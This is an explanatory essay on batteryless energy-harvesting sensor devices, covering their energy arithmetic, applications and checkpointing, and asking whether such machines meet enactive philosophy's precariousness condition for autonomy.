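# Batteryless energy-harvesting devices and the precariousness condition

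## How batteryless devices run on harvested energy

A batteryless energy-harvesting device is a small computer, usually a sensor with a radio, that has no battery or power cable. It draws electrical power from light, radio waves, heat or motion in its surroundings, a process called energy harvesting, and stores the energy in a small capacitor, called the energy buffer. The device runs once the buffer holds enough energy and stops when the buffer runs low.

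*Motion-Coupled Sensing* (Tahir, Baig and colleagues, 2026) describes a node that reports how full a waste bin is and runs entirely on the movement of the lid. When someone lifts the lid, a connecting rod turns a train of gears that spins a small electric motor about 43 times as fast as the hinge. The motor acts as a generator and charges a 1000-microfarad capacitor while the lid opens and closes, which takes a little over a second. During that time, a switch keeps the electronics disconnected so that they don't drain the capacitor early. The wake-up threshold is 11.5 volts. When the lid falls shut, a tilt switch connects the capacitor to the circuits. A microcontroller (a processor and its memory on a single chip) boots, measures the rubbish level with ultrasound, and sends the result over LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio technology. All of this takes under half a second. When the capacitor's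 voltage drops to about 3 volts, the converter that feeds the electronics cuts out, and the node stays off until somebody next opens the bin.

The whole job uses about 61 millijoules (a millijoule is one milliwatt sustained for one second). Booting takes 0.45 millijoules and the ultrasonic measurement about 3. The radio takes the remaining 57.5, which is why so much of the engineering in this field concerns when to transmit. During three weeks on a university campus, the bins sent their report after 99.3% of 5,945 lid movements. The same hardware succeeded 92% of the time on room doors and 94% on office cabinets, although those reports needed less energy. Gravity closes a bin lid in much the same way each time, while people move doors less regularly.

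The bin gets its energy in single bursts, each enough for one job, but most batteryless devices get a trickle. Sarvghadi, Gutiérrez Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Wake-on-Radio Communication for Batteryless IoT Systems*, built a solar node with a 570-microfarad capacitor and gave it enough light to harvest about 1.2 milliwatts (mW). The node used about 0.3 mW while checking the radio channel sixteen times a second, and an average of about 0.6 mW in a test with regular transmissions, so it could keep running under that light. When they disconnected the solar panel, the capacitor slowly drained and the node stopped. A power failure happens when the voltage of the energy buffer, in this case the capacitor, falls below the level the circuits need.

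### Where the energy comes from, and how much there is

Sliper, Cetinkaya and colleagues, in *Energy-Driven Computing*, collected representative figures for very small harvesters. Some of them:

| Source | Power density |
|---|---|
| Outdoor sunlight | 100 mW per cm² |
| Diffuse office light | 0.1 mW per cm² |
| Heat, through a thermoelectric element | 0.01 to 1 mW per cm² |
| Vibration, through a piezoelectric element | 0.2 mW per cm³ |
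| Glucose in the body | 0.18 mW per cm² |
| Heartbeat | 0.0012 mW per cm² |
| Radio waves | 0.0000002 to 0.001 mW per cm² |

The sunlight figure is the power of the sunlight itself, and a panel turns only part of that into electricity. *Intermittent Computing* (Lucia, Balaji and colleagues, 2017) gives more practical numbers. A solar harvester a few centimetres across typically yields between tens of microwatts and tens of milliwatts. Radio harvesting yields nanowatts from signals already in the air, and microwatts near a transmitter installed for the purpose. Mechanical harvesters range from push-buttons that generate nanowatts to knobs that generate several watts.

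A common low-power microcontroller running at 4 megahertz draws about 1 milliamp at 1.8 to 3.3 volts, so it uses 2 or 3 mW, even without a radio. In *A Survey of Prototyping Platforms for Intermittent Computing Research*, Williams and Hicks compared eight low-power boards and concluded that most embedded devices still use considerably more power than suitable harvesters supply. A sensor on an office desk with a square centimetre of solar panel needs at least thirty times the power its panel supplies.

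A device can operate despite that gap by storing energy in a buffer. It stays off while the buffer fills, runs briefly, and turns off again. The term "intermittent computing" covers both working in these bursts and the methods that let a program finish across many of them.

### Why a capacitor and not a battery

A battery would hold far more energy in the same space and prevent most of the interruptions, so leaving it out needs some justification. Josiah Hester and Jacob Sorber gave the usual one in the computing magazine XRDS (2019): batteries add size, weight and cost, create safety and environmental hazards, and wear out after three to five years even when recharged carefully. These drawbacks are tolerable for one person with one phone, but Hester and Sorber had in mind a trillion devices, many of them in places that are hard to reach.

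Stored energy is also easier to measure in a capacitor than in a battery. A battery's voltage is a poor guide to its remaining charge because the relation shifts with wear, temperature and use, while a capacitor's voltage follows directly from its stored energy. As Lucia and colleagues point out, this lets simple hardware or software react when the capacitor is full or nearly empty, and the device's whole on-and-off cycle depends on that.

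Capacitors hold little energy and leak it. Supercapacitors, a denser type, store about ten times as much but are somewhat larger and more expensive. Capacitors also age. Maruszewski, Duffee and colleagues (2026), in *Magnetic Tunnel Junctions for Timekeeping in Intermittent Computing Systems*, cite losses of up to half the capacitance within a year of repeated charging and discharging. With losses that large, devices that charge and discharge heavily seem unlikely to last the decades without maintenance that designers in this field often promise.

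### The arithmetic of one burst

Pushing a small amount of charge *dq* onto a capacitor at voltage *V* takes energy *V dq*. The charge already there is *q = CV*, where *C* is the capacitance, so adding up the contributions from zero gives a stored energy of ½*CV*². Models of harvesting nodes use this formula as a matter of course; it appears, for example, in *Adaptive Contention-based Random Access for Uplink Reporting in 3GPP Ambient IoT Networks* (2026). A device cannot use all of that energy, only the part between the voltage at which it switches on and the lower voltage at which it switches off:

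E = ½C(V_on² − V_off²)

For the waste bin, with 1000 microfarads, 11.5 volts and 3 volts, this gives 61.6 millijoules. The job used about 61 millijoules when measured, so the designers evidently fitted the threshold to the task with almost no margin. *Battery-less Long-Range LTE-M Water Leak Detector* (2026) describes a much larger energy store, in a leak detector that reports over the mobile phone network. The detector has a 1.5-farad supercapacitor and switches its load on at 4.87 volts and off at 3.67, so it has about 7.7 joules available, some 125 times as much as the bin.

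The device switches on at a higher voltage than the one at which it switches off. If the two voltages were equal, it would use energy as soon as it harvested it, and the buffer would never store enough for useful work, a problem Lucia and colleagues call thrashing.

A more typical small device might have a 100-microfarad buffer, switch on at 3.3 volts and off at 1.8 volts, use 3 mW when running, and harvest a constant 0.1 mW. This example ignores losses.

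- Usable energy: ½ × 0.0001 × (3.3² − 1.8²) = 0.00038 joules, or about 0.38 millijoules.
- Running time: the buffer drains at 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 mW, so the device runs for about 0.13 seconds.
- Recharging time: 0.38 millijoules at 0.1 mW takes about 3.8 seconds.

At 4 megahertz, the device runs roughly half a million clock cycles in 0.13 seconds, enough to read a sensor and do some calculation on the result. It then waits almost thirty times as long before running again. The full cycle takes about four seconds, so the device loses power about 22,000 times a day. Other devices lose power much more or much less often. Lucia and colleagues report failures hundreds of times per second, while Maruszewski and colleagues give charging and running times from milliseconds to several minutes.

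The device runs for 0.1/3, or one thirtieth, of the time. This share doesn't depend on the capacitance, because a capacitor twice the size makes both the bursts and the waits twice as long, and the device does the same amount of work per day. The capacitance does set the largest piece of work that the device can do without a break, which matters for tasks that can't be divided. The bin's radio message, for example, takes 57.5 millijoules, about 150 times what the small device can hold, so the small device could not send it in any number of bursts.

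A device that takes a long time to recharge can miss good opportunities to send data. *Mobile Backscatter Communication for the Battery-less Internet of Things* (Song, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a moving tag that sends data by reflecting a radio signal. Sending one packet when the signal is weak drains the tag's capacitor from 4.0 volts to 2.2. Recharging takes 9.5 seconds, and in the middle of that wait the tag passes through two seconds of strong signal without the energy to use it. Scheduling addresses how a device might better choose when to send.

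Real devices do worse than this arithmetic implies. Converters waste some of the energy. Sliper and colleagues discuss a sensor node with two conversion steps, each 80% efficient, which together deliver 64% of the harvest. Capacitors also leak constantly. If the harvest is smaller than the leakage, the voltage never reaches the switch-on level and the device never starts.

### What a power failure stops

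When a device runs out of power, it loses the contents of its volatile memory. This includes the processor's registers, which hold the values in use at that instant, and the working memory, or RAM. Non-volatile memory keeps its contents without power. Examples are flash, which is used in memory cards, and ferroelectric RAM (FRAM), which stores each bit as the electrical polarisation of a small piece of crystal. One microcontroller in Williams and Hicks's comparison, typical of those that researchers choose, has 8 kilobytes of volatile memory and 256 kilobytes of non-volatile memory.

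Some designers have tried making all of a device's memory non-volatile, but this uses more energy. Lucia and colleagues found that on one popular chip, accessing FRAM, a type of non-volatile memory, takes two to three times as much energy as accessing volatile memory. Flash has a worse problem, since it tolerates only a limited number of writes. According to Williams and Hicks, a typical intermittent system that saves its state to flash wears the memory out in days or weeks.

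When the voltage drops too far, the processor halts, which can happen between any two lines of the program. The registers and RAM lose their contents, including every intermediate result. The internal clock resets to zero, so after a restart the device has no record of whether it was off for a second or a night. Sensors lose their settings and must be configured again before they give a reading. Unless the engineers have provided a way to resume, such as a checkpoint (a copy of the program's state in non-volatile memory), the program starts again from its first line.

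A power failure also leaves much of the device unchanged. The program remains, along with anything the device wrote to non-volatile memory before the failure. So do the chip, circuit board, aerial, solar panel or generator, empty capacitor and case, none of which needed the harvested energy to hold together. A node that spends a month in a dark drawer keeps the same parts in the same arrangement, apart from the slow ageing that any object undergoes, and starts when light returns. Even the capacitor wear that Maruszewski and colleagues describe comes from charging and discharging as the device runs, not from a lack of energy.

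### Who builds them, and for what

Most people who build these devices work in university laboratories, and most of their devices are prototypes. The common aim is a sensor that needs no maintenance once installed. Lucia and colleagues list medical implants, swallowable sensors, monitors for bridges and other infrastructure, and very small satellites as applications. Changing a battery in any of these is expensive at best.

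The largest commercial effort involves tags for warehouse pallets. The company Wiliot makes a 2.4 by 4.4 centimetre tag that harvests radio waves and transmits its identity, the temperature and the humidity over Bluetooth (Wiliot, 2024). Supply Chain Dive reported that Walmart was using these tags in 500 stores and planned to expand to 4,600 retail locations and more than 40 distribution centres in 2026. The reported goal was 90 million tags by the end of that year. Even a fraction of that would far exceed the number of devices any laboratory has produced.

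The prototypes are more varied. *RF-Powered Batteryless Plant Movement Sensor for Precision Agriculture* (2025) describes a sensor that tracks a plant's movement using energy from radio waves. Penn Engineering's *Penn and Michigan Create World’s Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* (December 2025) announced light-powered swimming robots smaller than a grain of salt, each with an onboard computer. Uko (2026), in *Battery-free sensor powers up wirelessly via local circuitry radiation*, reported on a temperature sensor that draws power from nearby electrical wiring. The review *Energy Harvesting for Self-Powered Microsystems* (2026) includes a batteryless pacemaker that collected about 0.026 microjoules from each heartbeat and was still pacing pigs' hearts three weeks after the operation.

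The label "self-powered", which many of these projects use, is too strong. According to the same review, a device can run on harvested energy in a demonstration without achieving energy autonomy, which also requires supply and use to balance over time with little outside help. The leak detector, for example, gets its energy from a chemical reaction that starts when leaking water reaches it. It has no battery in the usual sense and nobody has to charge it, but the current design has to be replaced after one leak.

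### The philosophical question

Machines that stop when their energy supply stops resemble organisms, and this resemblance bears on a dispute in the philosophy of mind. Enactive philosophers hold that mind grows out of the way living things keep themselves going. They describe living things as precarious, which means, roughly, that a living thing's processes would run down without the organisation that those same processes maintain. A bacterium that runs out of food may slow down and wait, but if the shortage lasts, its membrane fails, its proteins break down, and it ceases to exist. Because its survival is never settled, food is good for it and poison is bad for it, and many enactivists think this is where meaning and concern begin. Ordinary computers seem to be the opposite, because they run on mains power that other people provide, and nothing they do makes much difference to whether they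 continue to exist.

A batteryless device is not easy to dismiss as a candidate for precariousness, because it has no guaranteed energy supply, may stop thousands of times a day, and can affect how much energy it gets. Hester and Sorber explain in XRDS that a solar panel's output depends on the capacitor's voltage, and so on how much energy the program has just used. Yet a power failure ends only the device's activity, and the device itself stays intact however long the outage lasts. Whether this kind of stopping counts as precariousness in any of the senses used by enactive philosophers, and what such machines would still lack if it does not, depends on exactly what the condition requires.

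## What the precariousness condition requires

Enactive philosophers now generally use the definition of precariousness that the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo wrote in *Extended Life* (2008) as part of a definition of autonomy. In this sense, an autonomous system consists of several processes that together produce and maintain an identity under precarious circumstances. The processes must form a closed network and be unable to continue outside it. Di Paolo needed both requirements because some systems meet only the first.

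### Di Paolo's definition

Di Paolo calls this kind of closure operational closure. Every process in the network depends on at least one other process in it, and is a condition for at least one other. Outside events can still affect a closed network. A bacterium, for example, constantly takes in sugar, releases waste and responds to warmth. The definition only determines which processes belong to the network. Sunlight warms the pond where the bacterium lives but doesn't depend on the bacterium, so it is outside the network. Waste drifting away from the cell depends on the cell, but it is also outside if it has no effect on the cell in return.

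Operational closure is easy to achieve. Di Paolo mentions two examples from computing. One is an artificial neural network whose units connect in loops and can excite one another in a pattern that sustains itself. The other is Bittorio, a simulation that Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch described in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). It is a ring of cells that change state by a fixed rule, and it can also hold a pattern. In both cases each part of the pattern depends on other parts and supports them in turn, so on a suitable reading the patterns are operationally closed. But if the pattern were erased, the units or cells would go on updating by the same rules. Di Paolo argues that if those rules are the processes that matter, the pattern does nothing to keep them going.

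The precariousness condition excludes such cases. Circumstances are precarious when the constituent processes, taken separately, would tend to run down or stop without the system's organisation "in an otherwise equivalent physical situation". The quoted phrase means that temperature, food, water and power all stay the same, and only the organisation is removed. The processes must also depend on the organisation to continue. It isn't enough for one process to speed up, slow down or otherwise adjust another.

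A candle flame is a first example. *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons* (2025), which discusses the work of the philosopher Mark Bickhard, describes how a flame keeps itself hot enough to burn. Its heat vaporises more wax and sets up convection, which brings in fresh oxygen and carries off waste gases. When someone blows the flame out, the wax, wick and air remain in nearly the same state as a second earlier, but nothing burns, because evaporation, convection and combustion depend on one another.

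*Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) studies growing neural cellular automata, which are harder to place. These are grids in which a small trained neural network sets each cell's next state, and the cells grow into a shape and regrow it after damage. The finished shape persists through continual small changes, and when the experimenters suppressed those changes, it recovered less well from damage. The paper presents this as an empirical analogue of precariousness. It is a closer analogue than Bittorio, because interrupting the activity weakens the organisation. But the trained network stays the same whether or not the shape survives, so Di Paolo's objection to Bittorio seems to apply to this case too.

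The definition is based on an idea from the philosopher Hans Jonas, whose book *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) Di Paolo draws on. An organism keeps its form while constantly replacing its matter, so it is free of any particular atoms. It can keep this freedom only by continually finding new matter, which makes it a "needful freedom". Jonas thought that freedom and precariousness had grown together in the history of life. For instance, an animal can notice food at a distance and go after it, but moving takes a lot of energy, and the animal may have to go a long time between meals. A sensor node lacks both this freedom and this need, because it keeps the same atoms throughout its service life and has no use for others.

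### Cutting the power and removing the organisation

Four processes are enough to describe a simple solar node. The panel charges the capacitor, a converter turns the capacitor's changing voltage into a steady one, an oscillator produces clock ticks, and the processor runs its program. Without light, the capacitor drains and all four processes stop.

A power cut doesn't show whether a device's processes depend on one another, as Di Paolo's definition of precariousness requires, because it removes an outside condition from all of them at once. Ten lamps on one extension lead also go out together when somebody pulls the plug, though no lamp depends on any other. Testing for precariousness as he defines it requires keeping the energy supply on while removing the organisation of the processes.

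An engineer could run that experiment by moving the panel, the oscillator and the processor to separate benches and giving each its normal operating conditions. The panel would still produce current in the light, the oscillator would still tick, and the processor would still run the program in its memory. The parts would last about as long as they would have in the node.

A bacterium would fare differently. If a biologist broke one open in a dish with plenty of sugar, some reactions would continue for a while because the enzymes that drive them would still be there. But enzymes degrade, and a cell replaces them using ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble proteins, which also need replacing. Without the cell's organisation, this upkeep would stop, and the reactions would run down even with sugar left in the dish.

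So the node stops when it runs out of energy, even though its organisation is intact. A bacterium's processes fail when it loses its organisation, even if energy is still available. Bacteria can also starve, but a long enough shortage of energy destroys a bacterium's organisation too, because the cell uses energy to hold itself together.

Di Paolo makes a related point about systems far from equilibrium, which would settle into a state of rest without a continuing flow of energy or matter. All of them need resources, but according to Di Paolo, organisms differ because the way they maintain themselves depends on the particular kind of decay they have to counteract. *Pregnant Agencies* similarly argues that every far-from-equilibrium system tends to decay, but only living ones actively work against it. The candle flame is a hard case for this distinction because it draws in its own oxygen.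 The solar node is an easier case. Although it needs energy to run, nothing it does with that energy repairs its panel or solder joints.

Kathryn Nave's doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Every body's gotta eat* (2022), describes a much larger machine with the same character, the control centre of Britain's electricity grid. The centre matches supply to demand to hold the network at 400 kilovolts, and it runs on electricity itself. If it failed, backup generators would keep it going for a time, and then it would stop. Unlike most sensor nodes, it therefore depends on its own success. Yet its transistors and copper wires would remain unchanged, and it could resume work once the supply returned.

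The bench experiment may not be a fair test, because the engineer supplied the processor with a steady voltage. In the working node, the converter provides that voltage. If the converter is part of the organisation, removing the organisation should also remove the steady voltage, and the processor would then stop even with the light still on.

Closure, however, also requires the panel, capacitor and converter to depend on the processor. In an ordinary node, all three can work without it, and the capacitor fills faster when the processor isn't drawing energy from it. As Hester and Sorber pointed out, the program does affect how much energy the panel yields, but the panel can produce current without the program.

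A designer could easily add the missing dependence by using a converter that works only while it receives a clock signal from the processor, and a processor that runs only on the converter's output. Once started, each keeps the other running, and interrupting either one stops both even while the light is still on. This circuit has operational closure, and it also meets the precariousness condition, read literally, because its processes run down without the organisation. The change would add very little to the cost of the node, and it is hard to believe that it would bring the node any closer to having a mind.

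Di Paolo could answer, as in the case of Bittorio, that the relevant processes are the ones inside the transistors, and that a transistor responds to voltage in the same way whether or not the loop exists. This seems right, but it relies on a judgement about which processes are relevant, and the definition does not explain how to make that judgement.

### Three senses of metabolism

In *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1998), the philosopher of cognitive science Margaret Boden addressed a similar problem in artificial life, a field whose researchers build programs and robots with some properties of living things. The ecologist Tom Ray had written self-copying programs that competed for computer memory, and he regarded them as new forms of life. Boden thought that whether they were alive depended on the meaning of "metabolism", and she distinguished three senses of the word.

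The weakest requirement is energy dependence, which means that a thing needs energy to exist and to go on existing. Ray's programs meet it, since they vanish when someone unplugs the computers. A batteryless sensor needs energy to operate, but its hardware still exists without power. The sensor would meet the requirement only if we counted the current run of its program, rather than the hardware, as the thing that must go on existing.

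In a stronger sense, to metabolise is to have one's own packet of energy and use it to power behaviour. Boden's example is Elmer and Elsie, two wheeled robots that the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built around 1950. These "tortoises" roamed the floor and stopped from time to time to recharge their batteries. Boden accepts that such robots would count as alive by this standard. The simulated animals in the computer game *Creatures* would not, although they get hungry and have a model of glucose metabolism, because their energy levels are only numbers and the real energy comes from a wall socket.

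Batteryless devices fit this sense very well. The waste-bin sensor, for example, uses the energy from one movement of the lid to send one report. That energy is real and belongs to one device, which stops when the energy runs out. A Grey Walter tortoise had a battery, so it could run much longer before its energy supply mattered.

What this sense leaves out, as Boden notes, is any account of where the body comes from. Biologists can't take the body for granted, and they use "metabolism" in a sense that includes self-production. An organism uses energy and matter to build and repair itself as well as to act. It has to store energy, convert it into forms that many different reactions can use, and deal with the waste. Boden thinks that only a complex set of interlocking biochemical processes could do all this, and concludes that the robots of the time were not truly embodied, because no metabolism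 had created their bodies or maintained them. (Boden leaves open whether such a metabolism might pause, as it may in a frozen spore.)

Batteryless devices use the energy they harvest for computing, sensing and transmitting, not for producing or maintaining their own parts. Some proposals for precarious machines nevertheless treat stopping for lack of energy as a separate form of precariousness, called energetic precarity. In Boden's terms, energetic precarity requires that a system depend on energy, and perhaps that it have its own packet of energy, but not that it produce itself. This property is real, and batteryless devices have more of it than almost any other machine. It is less clear that it should be called precariousness, because a thing can have it without any of its parts depending on the others to keep from falling apart.

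### Where a system's limits come from

Organisms and batteryless devices both have viability limits, which are conditions they can't go beyond. A person dies if their blood gets too hot, and the small device with a 100-microfarad buffer stops at 1.8 volts. Two systems can have limits that look alike on a graph but have very different origins.

McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2026), in *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology*, distinguish extrinsic from intrinsic viability. A limit is extrinsic when a modeller or designer sets it, as in one simulation they discuss, which treats an *E. coli* bacterium as dead once a hole in its cell wall exceeds a chosen size. Most models of cells use extrinsic limits, and even laboratory biologists usually measure signs of death rather than death itself. A limit is intrinsic when it follows from the network of processes that regenerates the cell.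 For example, a cell can recover after the outer membranes of its mitochondria (the structures that supply most of its usable energy) become porous, if enough mitochondria survive to keep its metabolism from collapsing and to repopulate the cell. Biologists once thought this damage committed the cell to dying, but the real threshold depends on what the rest of the cell can still do.

Nobody can yet work out the intrinsic limit of a real cell from its chemistry. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (2024), Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul worked out the intrinsic limit of something far simpler, a moving pattern in the Game of Life.

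The Game of Life is a grid of square cells that are either on or off and all update together. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are, and every other cell is off. A glider is a pattern of five "on" cells that recovers its shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. Gliders emerge from the rules without being specified in them, and a collision can break one up into cells that no longer form a glider.

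Beer and colleagues treat each change or persistence of a cell's state as a process. A process takes a block of nine cells and produces the middle cell's next state, which helps determine what other processes can happen at the next step. They traced these dependencies for gliders in many kinds of surroundings and obtained a network of 352 processes joined by 5,912 links. Thirty-two of the processes have incoming links but no outgoing ones. These correspond to cells that the glider sheds as it moves and, like the bacterium's waste, are outside the operational closure. The other 320 form the closed network.

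The next steps recover the limit from the network. The researchers assembled the processes, which fit together spatially like jigsaw pieces, and got the glider's sixteen possible forms: two shapes, each in four orientations and two mirror images. They then used the same network to derive every change in the surroundings that a glider can survive. Finally, they counted arrangements of 78 cells, enough to hold the glider, its immediate surroundings and the next layer out. The outer layer matters because a moving glider takes over some of the cells next to it, and what those cells do depends on the cells beyond them.

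There are 2⁷⁸ such arrangements, or about 3 × 10²³. Roughly 1.44 × 10¹⁷ have a glider in the middle. In about 1.83 × 10¹⁴ of these, the glider survives the next step:

1.83 × 10¹⁴ / 1.44 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

In the other 99.87%, the glider breaks up. The count gives equal weight to every arrangement, and most arrangements are crowded, so this figure is not the chance that a glider breaks up at any given moment. In empty space a glider lasts forever. The result is useful because the glider's organisation and the rules of the grid determine the boundary between survival and destruction, so nobody had to choose it.

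An intrinsic limit still depends on a decision about what counts as the same individual. Beer and colleagues count a glider as destroyed if anything disrupts its organisation, even for one step. If they had allowed a glider to break up and immediately re-form, the boundary would have been elsewhere.

The device's voltage limits, by comparison, are extrinsic. The designers of the waste-bin sensor chose its wake-up threshold and the converter whose cut-out voltage turns it off. Physics also sets a floor, since transistors need a certain voltage to work, but that floor limits what the device can do. The device still exists below it, whereas a glider ceases to exist below its own limit. Thomas Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, notes that a system with an extrinsic limit need not be capable of disintegrating, a description that fits a sensor with a discharged capacitor well.

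One could again consider the current run of the program instead of the device, since the run does end at the limit. That makes the limit closer to being intrinsic, but not fully so, because the run neither makes nor maintains the circuits whose requirements set the voltage limit.

Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, had already used the glider to divide precariousness into systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. The types differ in which features of a system are hardwired and which emerge, and so can fall apart without upkeep. Systemic fragility gives a glider its intrinsic limit, because the glider emerges from an underlying medium and can decay back into it. Processual fragility fits the clause in Di Paolo's definition about constituent processes that run down on their own. Thermodynamic fragility fits the dependence of flames and organisms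 on a flow of energy or matter.

The division also helps explain how a glider can be fragile as a whole when the rules beneath it are not. The rules of the Game of Life stay in force after a glider breaks up, just as Bittorio's do when its pattern disappears, so Di Paolo's earlier argument seems to disqualify both. Beer and colleagues avoid this by treating a process as a rule acting on a particular arrangement of cells. The rule is hardwired, but the arrangement comes from other processes and is easily lost.

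In a batteryless device nearly everything is hardwired, including the chips, the wiring and the stored program. The charge on the capacitor and the state of the running program need upkeep. Both disappear without a flow of energy, so the device's activity has something like thermodynamic fragility. The hardware lacks the glider's systemic fragility, because it doesn't emerge from the device's activity and doesn't dissolve when that activity ends.

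### Closure of constraints

Nave argues that too many systems satisfy both operational closure and precariousness. Suppose someone programs a robot to play swingball, a game in which players hit a ball on a string around a pole. The robot's strokes keep the ball circling, and the ball's return triggers the next stroke. If the strokes stopped, the ball would end up hanging from its string, and if the ball stopped, the robot's arm would stay still even with its power on. The two processes form a closed network, and neither continues alone. If the robot also adjusted its strokes to the wind, it would begin to look adaptive, meaning able to detect that it is heading towards its viability limits and turn away. The water cycle and tornadoes also satisfy both conditions, and a candle flame presumably does too.

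Enactive philosophers have seen part of this difficulty. Thompson and Di Paolo, whom Nave quotes, concede that all material processes are precarious if one waits long enough, but reply that the test is whether a process stops without the network's support. The swingball robot also passes this test.

According to Nave, the robot and ball differ from an organism in two ways. Neither the hitting nor the swinging helps secure the energy both need, and the arm, string and pole remain intact without any energy. A machine that harvests its own power could overcome the first difference, at least in part. The second would remain, and Nave thinks it shows that the usual definition misplaces closure, because it covers activities but not the structures that make them possible.

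Nave instead favours closure of constraints, an idea that comes from Maël Montévil, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio. A constraint shapes a process while staying unchanged for as long as the process takes. The cylinder of a steam engine is a constraint because it makes hot steam push a piston rather than spread into the air. An enzyme is another, since it speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged.

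A set of constraints *C* is closed if two things hold for every constraint *Cᵢ* in it:

- *Cᵢ* depends directly on at least one other constraint in *C*.
- At least one other constraint in *C* depends on *Cᵢ*.

The form is the same as in operational closure, but with constraints in place of processes. A constraint can be unchanging and still depend on something else for its upkeep, because the two hold on different timescales. An enzyme stays the same while it speeds up a single reaction, but over a longer period it degrades and the cell has to build a replacement. Ribosomes constrain that building process, and they also wear out and need replacing.

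Nave uses a water wheel to show how demanding the requirement is. The wheel powers an automatic digger that keeps re-digging a channel through poor, constantly collapsing soil, and the channel carries the water that turns the wheel. The system's activity maintains one of its own structures, the channel, and would end if the channel were lost. The system still falls short of closure, because the digger and the wheel are also constraints, and nothing in the system makes or repairs them.

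A batteryless device meets less of the condition than the digger does. Its converter, switches and capacitor are constraints, because they all channel energy, but none of them relies on the others to keep existing. Capacitors and flash memory wear out, but running the device only adds to the damage. The converter and processor that keep each other running fail the condition for the same reason as the ordinary node, because their loop maintains a voltage and a clock signal but no components.

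The voltage on a batteryless device's capacitor is similar in some ways to a membrane potential, the voltage a cell maintains across its membrane by moving ions from one side to the other. The capacitor's voltage leaks away, needs constant topping up, and determines what the rest of the system can do. *Modeling non-dual awareness via constraint closure* (2026), which summarises Nave's later work, lists membrane potentials among the "precarious constraints" that a throughput of energy and matter directly sustains. A batteryless device therefore seems to have one precarious constraint, but it has no part in making its capacitor, whereas a cell also builds its own membrane.

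Closure of constraints creates a problem for enactive philosophers, who want to explain minds, because much of what people and animals care about has little direct effect on their metabolism. Partly for this reason, Di Paolo framed autonomy in general terms, so that a network of processes could have norms of its own without being a metabolism. A criterion based on building bodies separates cells from swingball robots much more cleanly, but Nave acknowledges that enactive philosophers must then explain how purposes that begin in metabolism extend to the rest of mental life.

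An ordinary batteryless sensor meets neither of the two criteria, so the choice between them does not affect how it is classified. The choice matters for machines whose processes depend on one another in loops, and for machines that help to secure their own energy. These machines could satisfy the wording of Di Paolo's definition even if all their parts were as durable as any other hardware.

### Tests for a machine

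These accounts provide seven tests, and a machine may pass some of them and fail others:

1. Energy dependence: does the machine stop when its energy supply runs out, and if so, does only its activity end or does the machine itself cease to exist?
2. Energy packets: does it collect, store and spend a limited supply of energy of its own?
3. Operational closure: does every process in the network depend on another process in the network, and is it a condition for at least one other?
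4. The precariousness condition: if the energy supply and all other circumstances stay the same, do the processes run down once the organisation is gone?
5. Intrinsic viability: do the machine's limits follow from its own organisation, so that beyond them it no longer exists, or did a designer or observer set them?
6. Adaptivity: can the machine detect that it is heading towards those limits and act so as to turn away?
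7. Self-production: does it use energy and matter to build and repair the parts that do the work, to the point where those parts form a closed set of constraints?

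## Saving and losing state when the power fails

A program that restarts from the beginning after every power failure can finish only if all of it fits into one burst. In *Mementos*, Ransford, Sorber and Fu (2011) called programs that don't fit "Sisyphean", after the king in Greek myth who must forever roll the same boulder uphill. They studied the WISP, a batteryless sensor tag that harvests radio waves from an RFID reader (a machine that powers and reads electronic tags). Its 10-microfarad capacitor stores about 100 microjoules, and the tag is likely to lose power roughly every tenth of a second.

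One of Ransford and colleagues' test programs takes 64 accelerometer readings and computes their minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation. With unlimited power, it needs 157,635 clock cycles, or about 0.16 seconds. They recorded how a tag's supply voltage varied as they moved it near a reader. When they ran the program in a simulator against ten of these recordings, it did not finish in any of them.

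### Checkpoints

Mementos is software that lets such programs finish by saving their state as they run. It adds energy checks to the program, either at the end of every pass through a loop or after every function call. Each check measures the capacitor's voltage. If the voltage is above a threshold, the program continues. If not, Mementos copies the registers, the global variables and the used part of working memory to flash. When the program next starts, Mementos copies them back, finishing with the register that holds the address of the next instruction, so the program resumes from there.

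The threshold has to leave enough energy for the copying. A capacitor of capacitance *C* that supplies a steady current *I* loses *It/C* volts in time *t*. In the example that Ransford and colleagues give, the chip draws 238 microamps, takes 17.5 milliseconds to write a 200-byte checkpoint, and can't write to flash below 2.2 volts. For the WISP's capacitor:

0.000238 × 0.0175 / 0.00001 ≈ 0.42 volts

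Mementos must start copying a checkpoint before the voltage falls below about 2.62 volts. The power may still fail during the copying, so Mementos writes a fixed marker at the end of each checkpoint. A checkpoint without the marker is incomplete, and the previous checkpoint stays valid until a newer one is complete.

With Mementos the accelerometer program did finish, but in tests where each burst began with the same amount of energy, it used between 65% and 360% more cycles than an uninterrupted run. An ideal version that always saved at the last possible moment would have used 25% more than the uninterrupted run. The number of bursts needed depended heavily on the threshold. Against one recorded supply, with checks in every loop, the program needed 89 bursts at a threshold of 2.6 volts, 13 at 2.8 and 46 at 3.0. At 3.2 volts it hadn't finished after 500, because it spent nearly all its energy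 restoring one checkpoint and writing the next. Singla and Sarangi (2022), in *A Survey and Experimental Analysis of Checkpointing Techniques for Energy Harvesting Devices*, make the general point that too many checkpoints use up energy that could have run the program, while too few can leave it repeating the same work forever.

Other designs save once per burst, just before the power fails. A circuit monitors the voltage and interrupts the program when the voltage gets low, so the program doesn't need to check it. If the device saves everything and then stops, it has nothing to repeat when it restarts. However, the device needs the extra circuit and must reserve some energy for the save. The voltage threshold is also hard to choose because the amount of state to save can vary.

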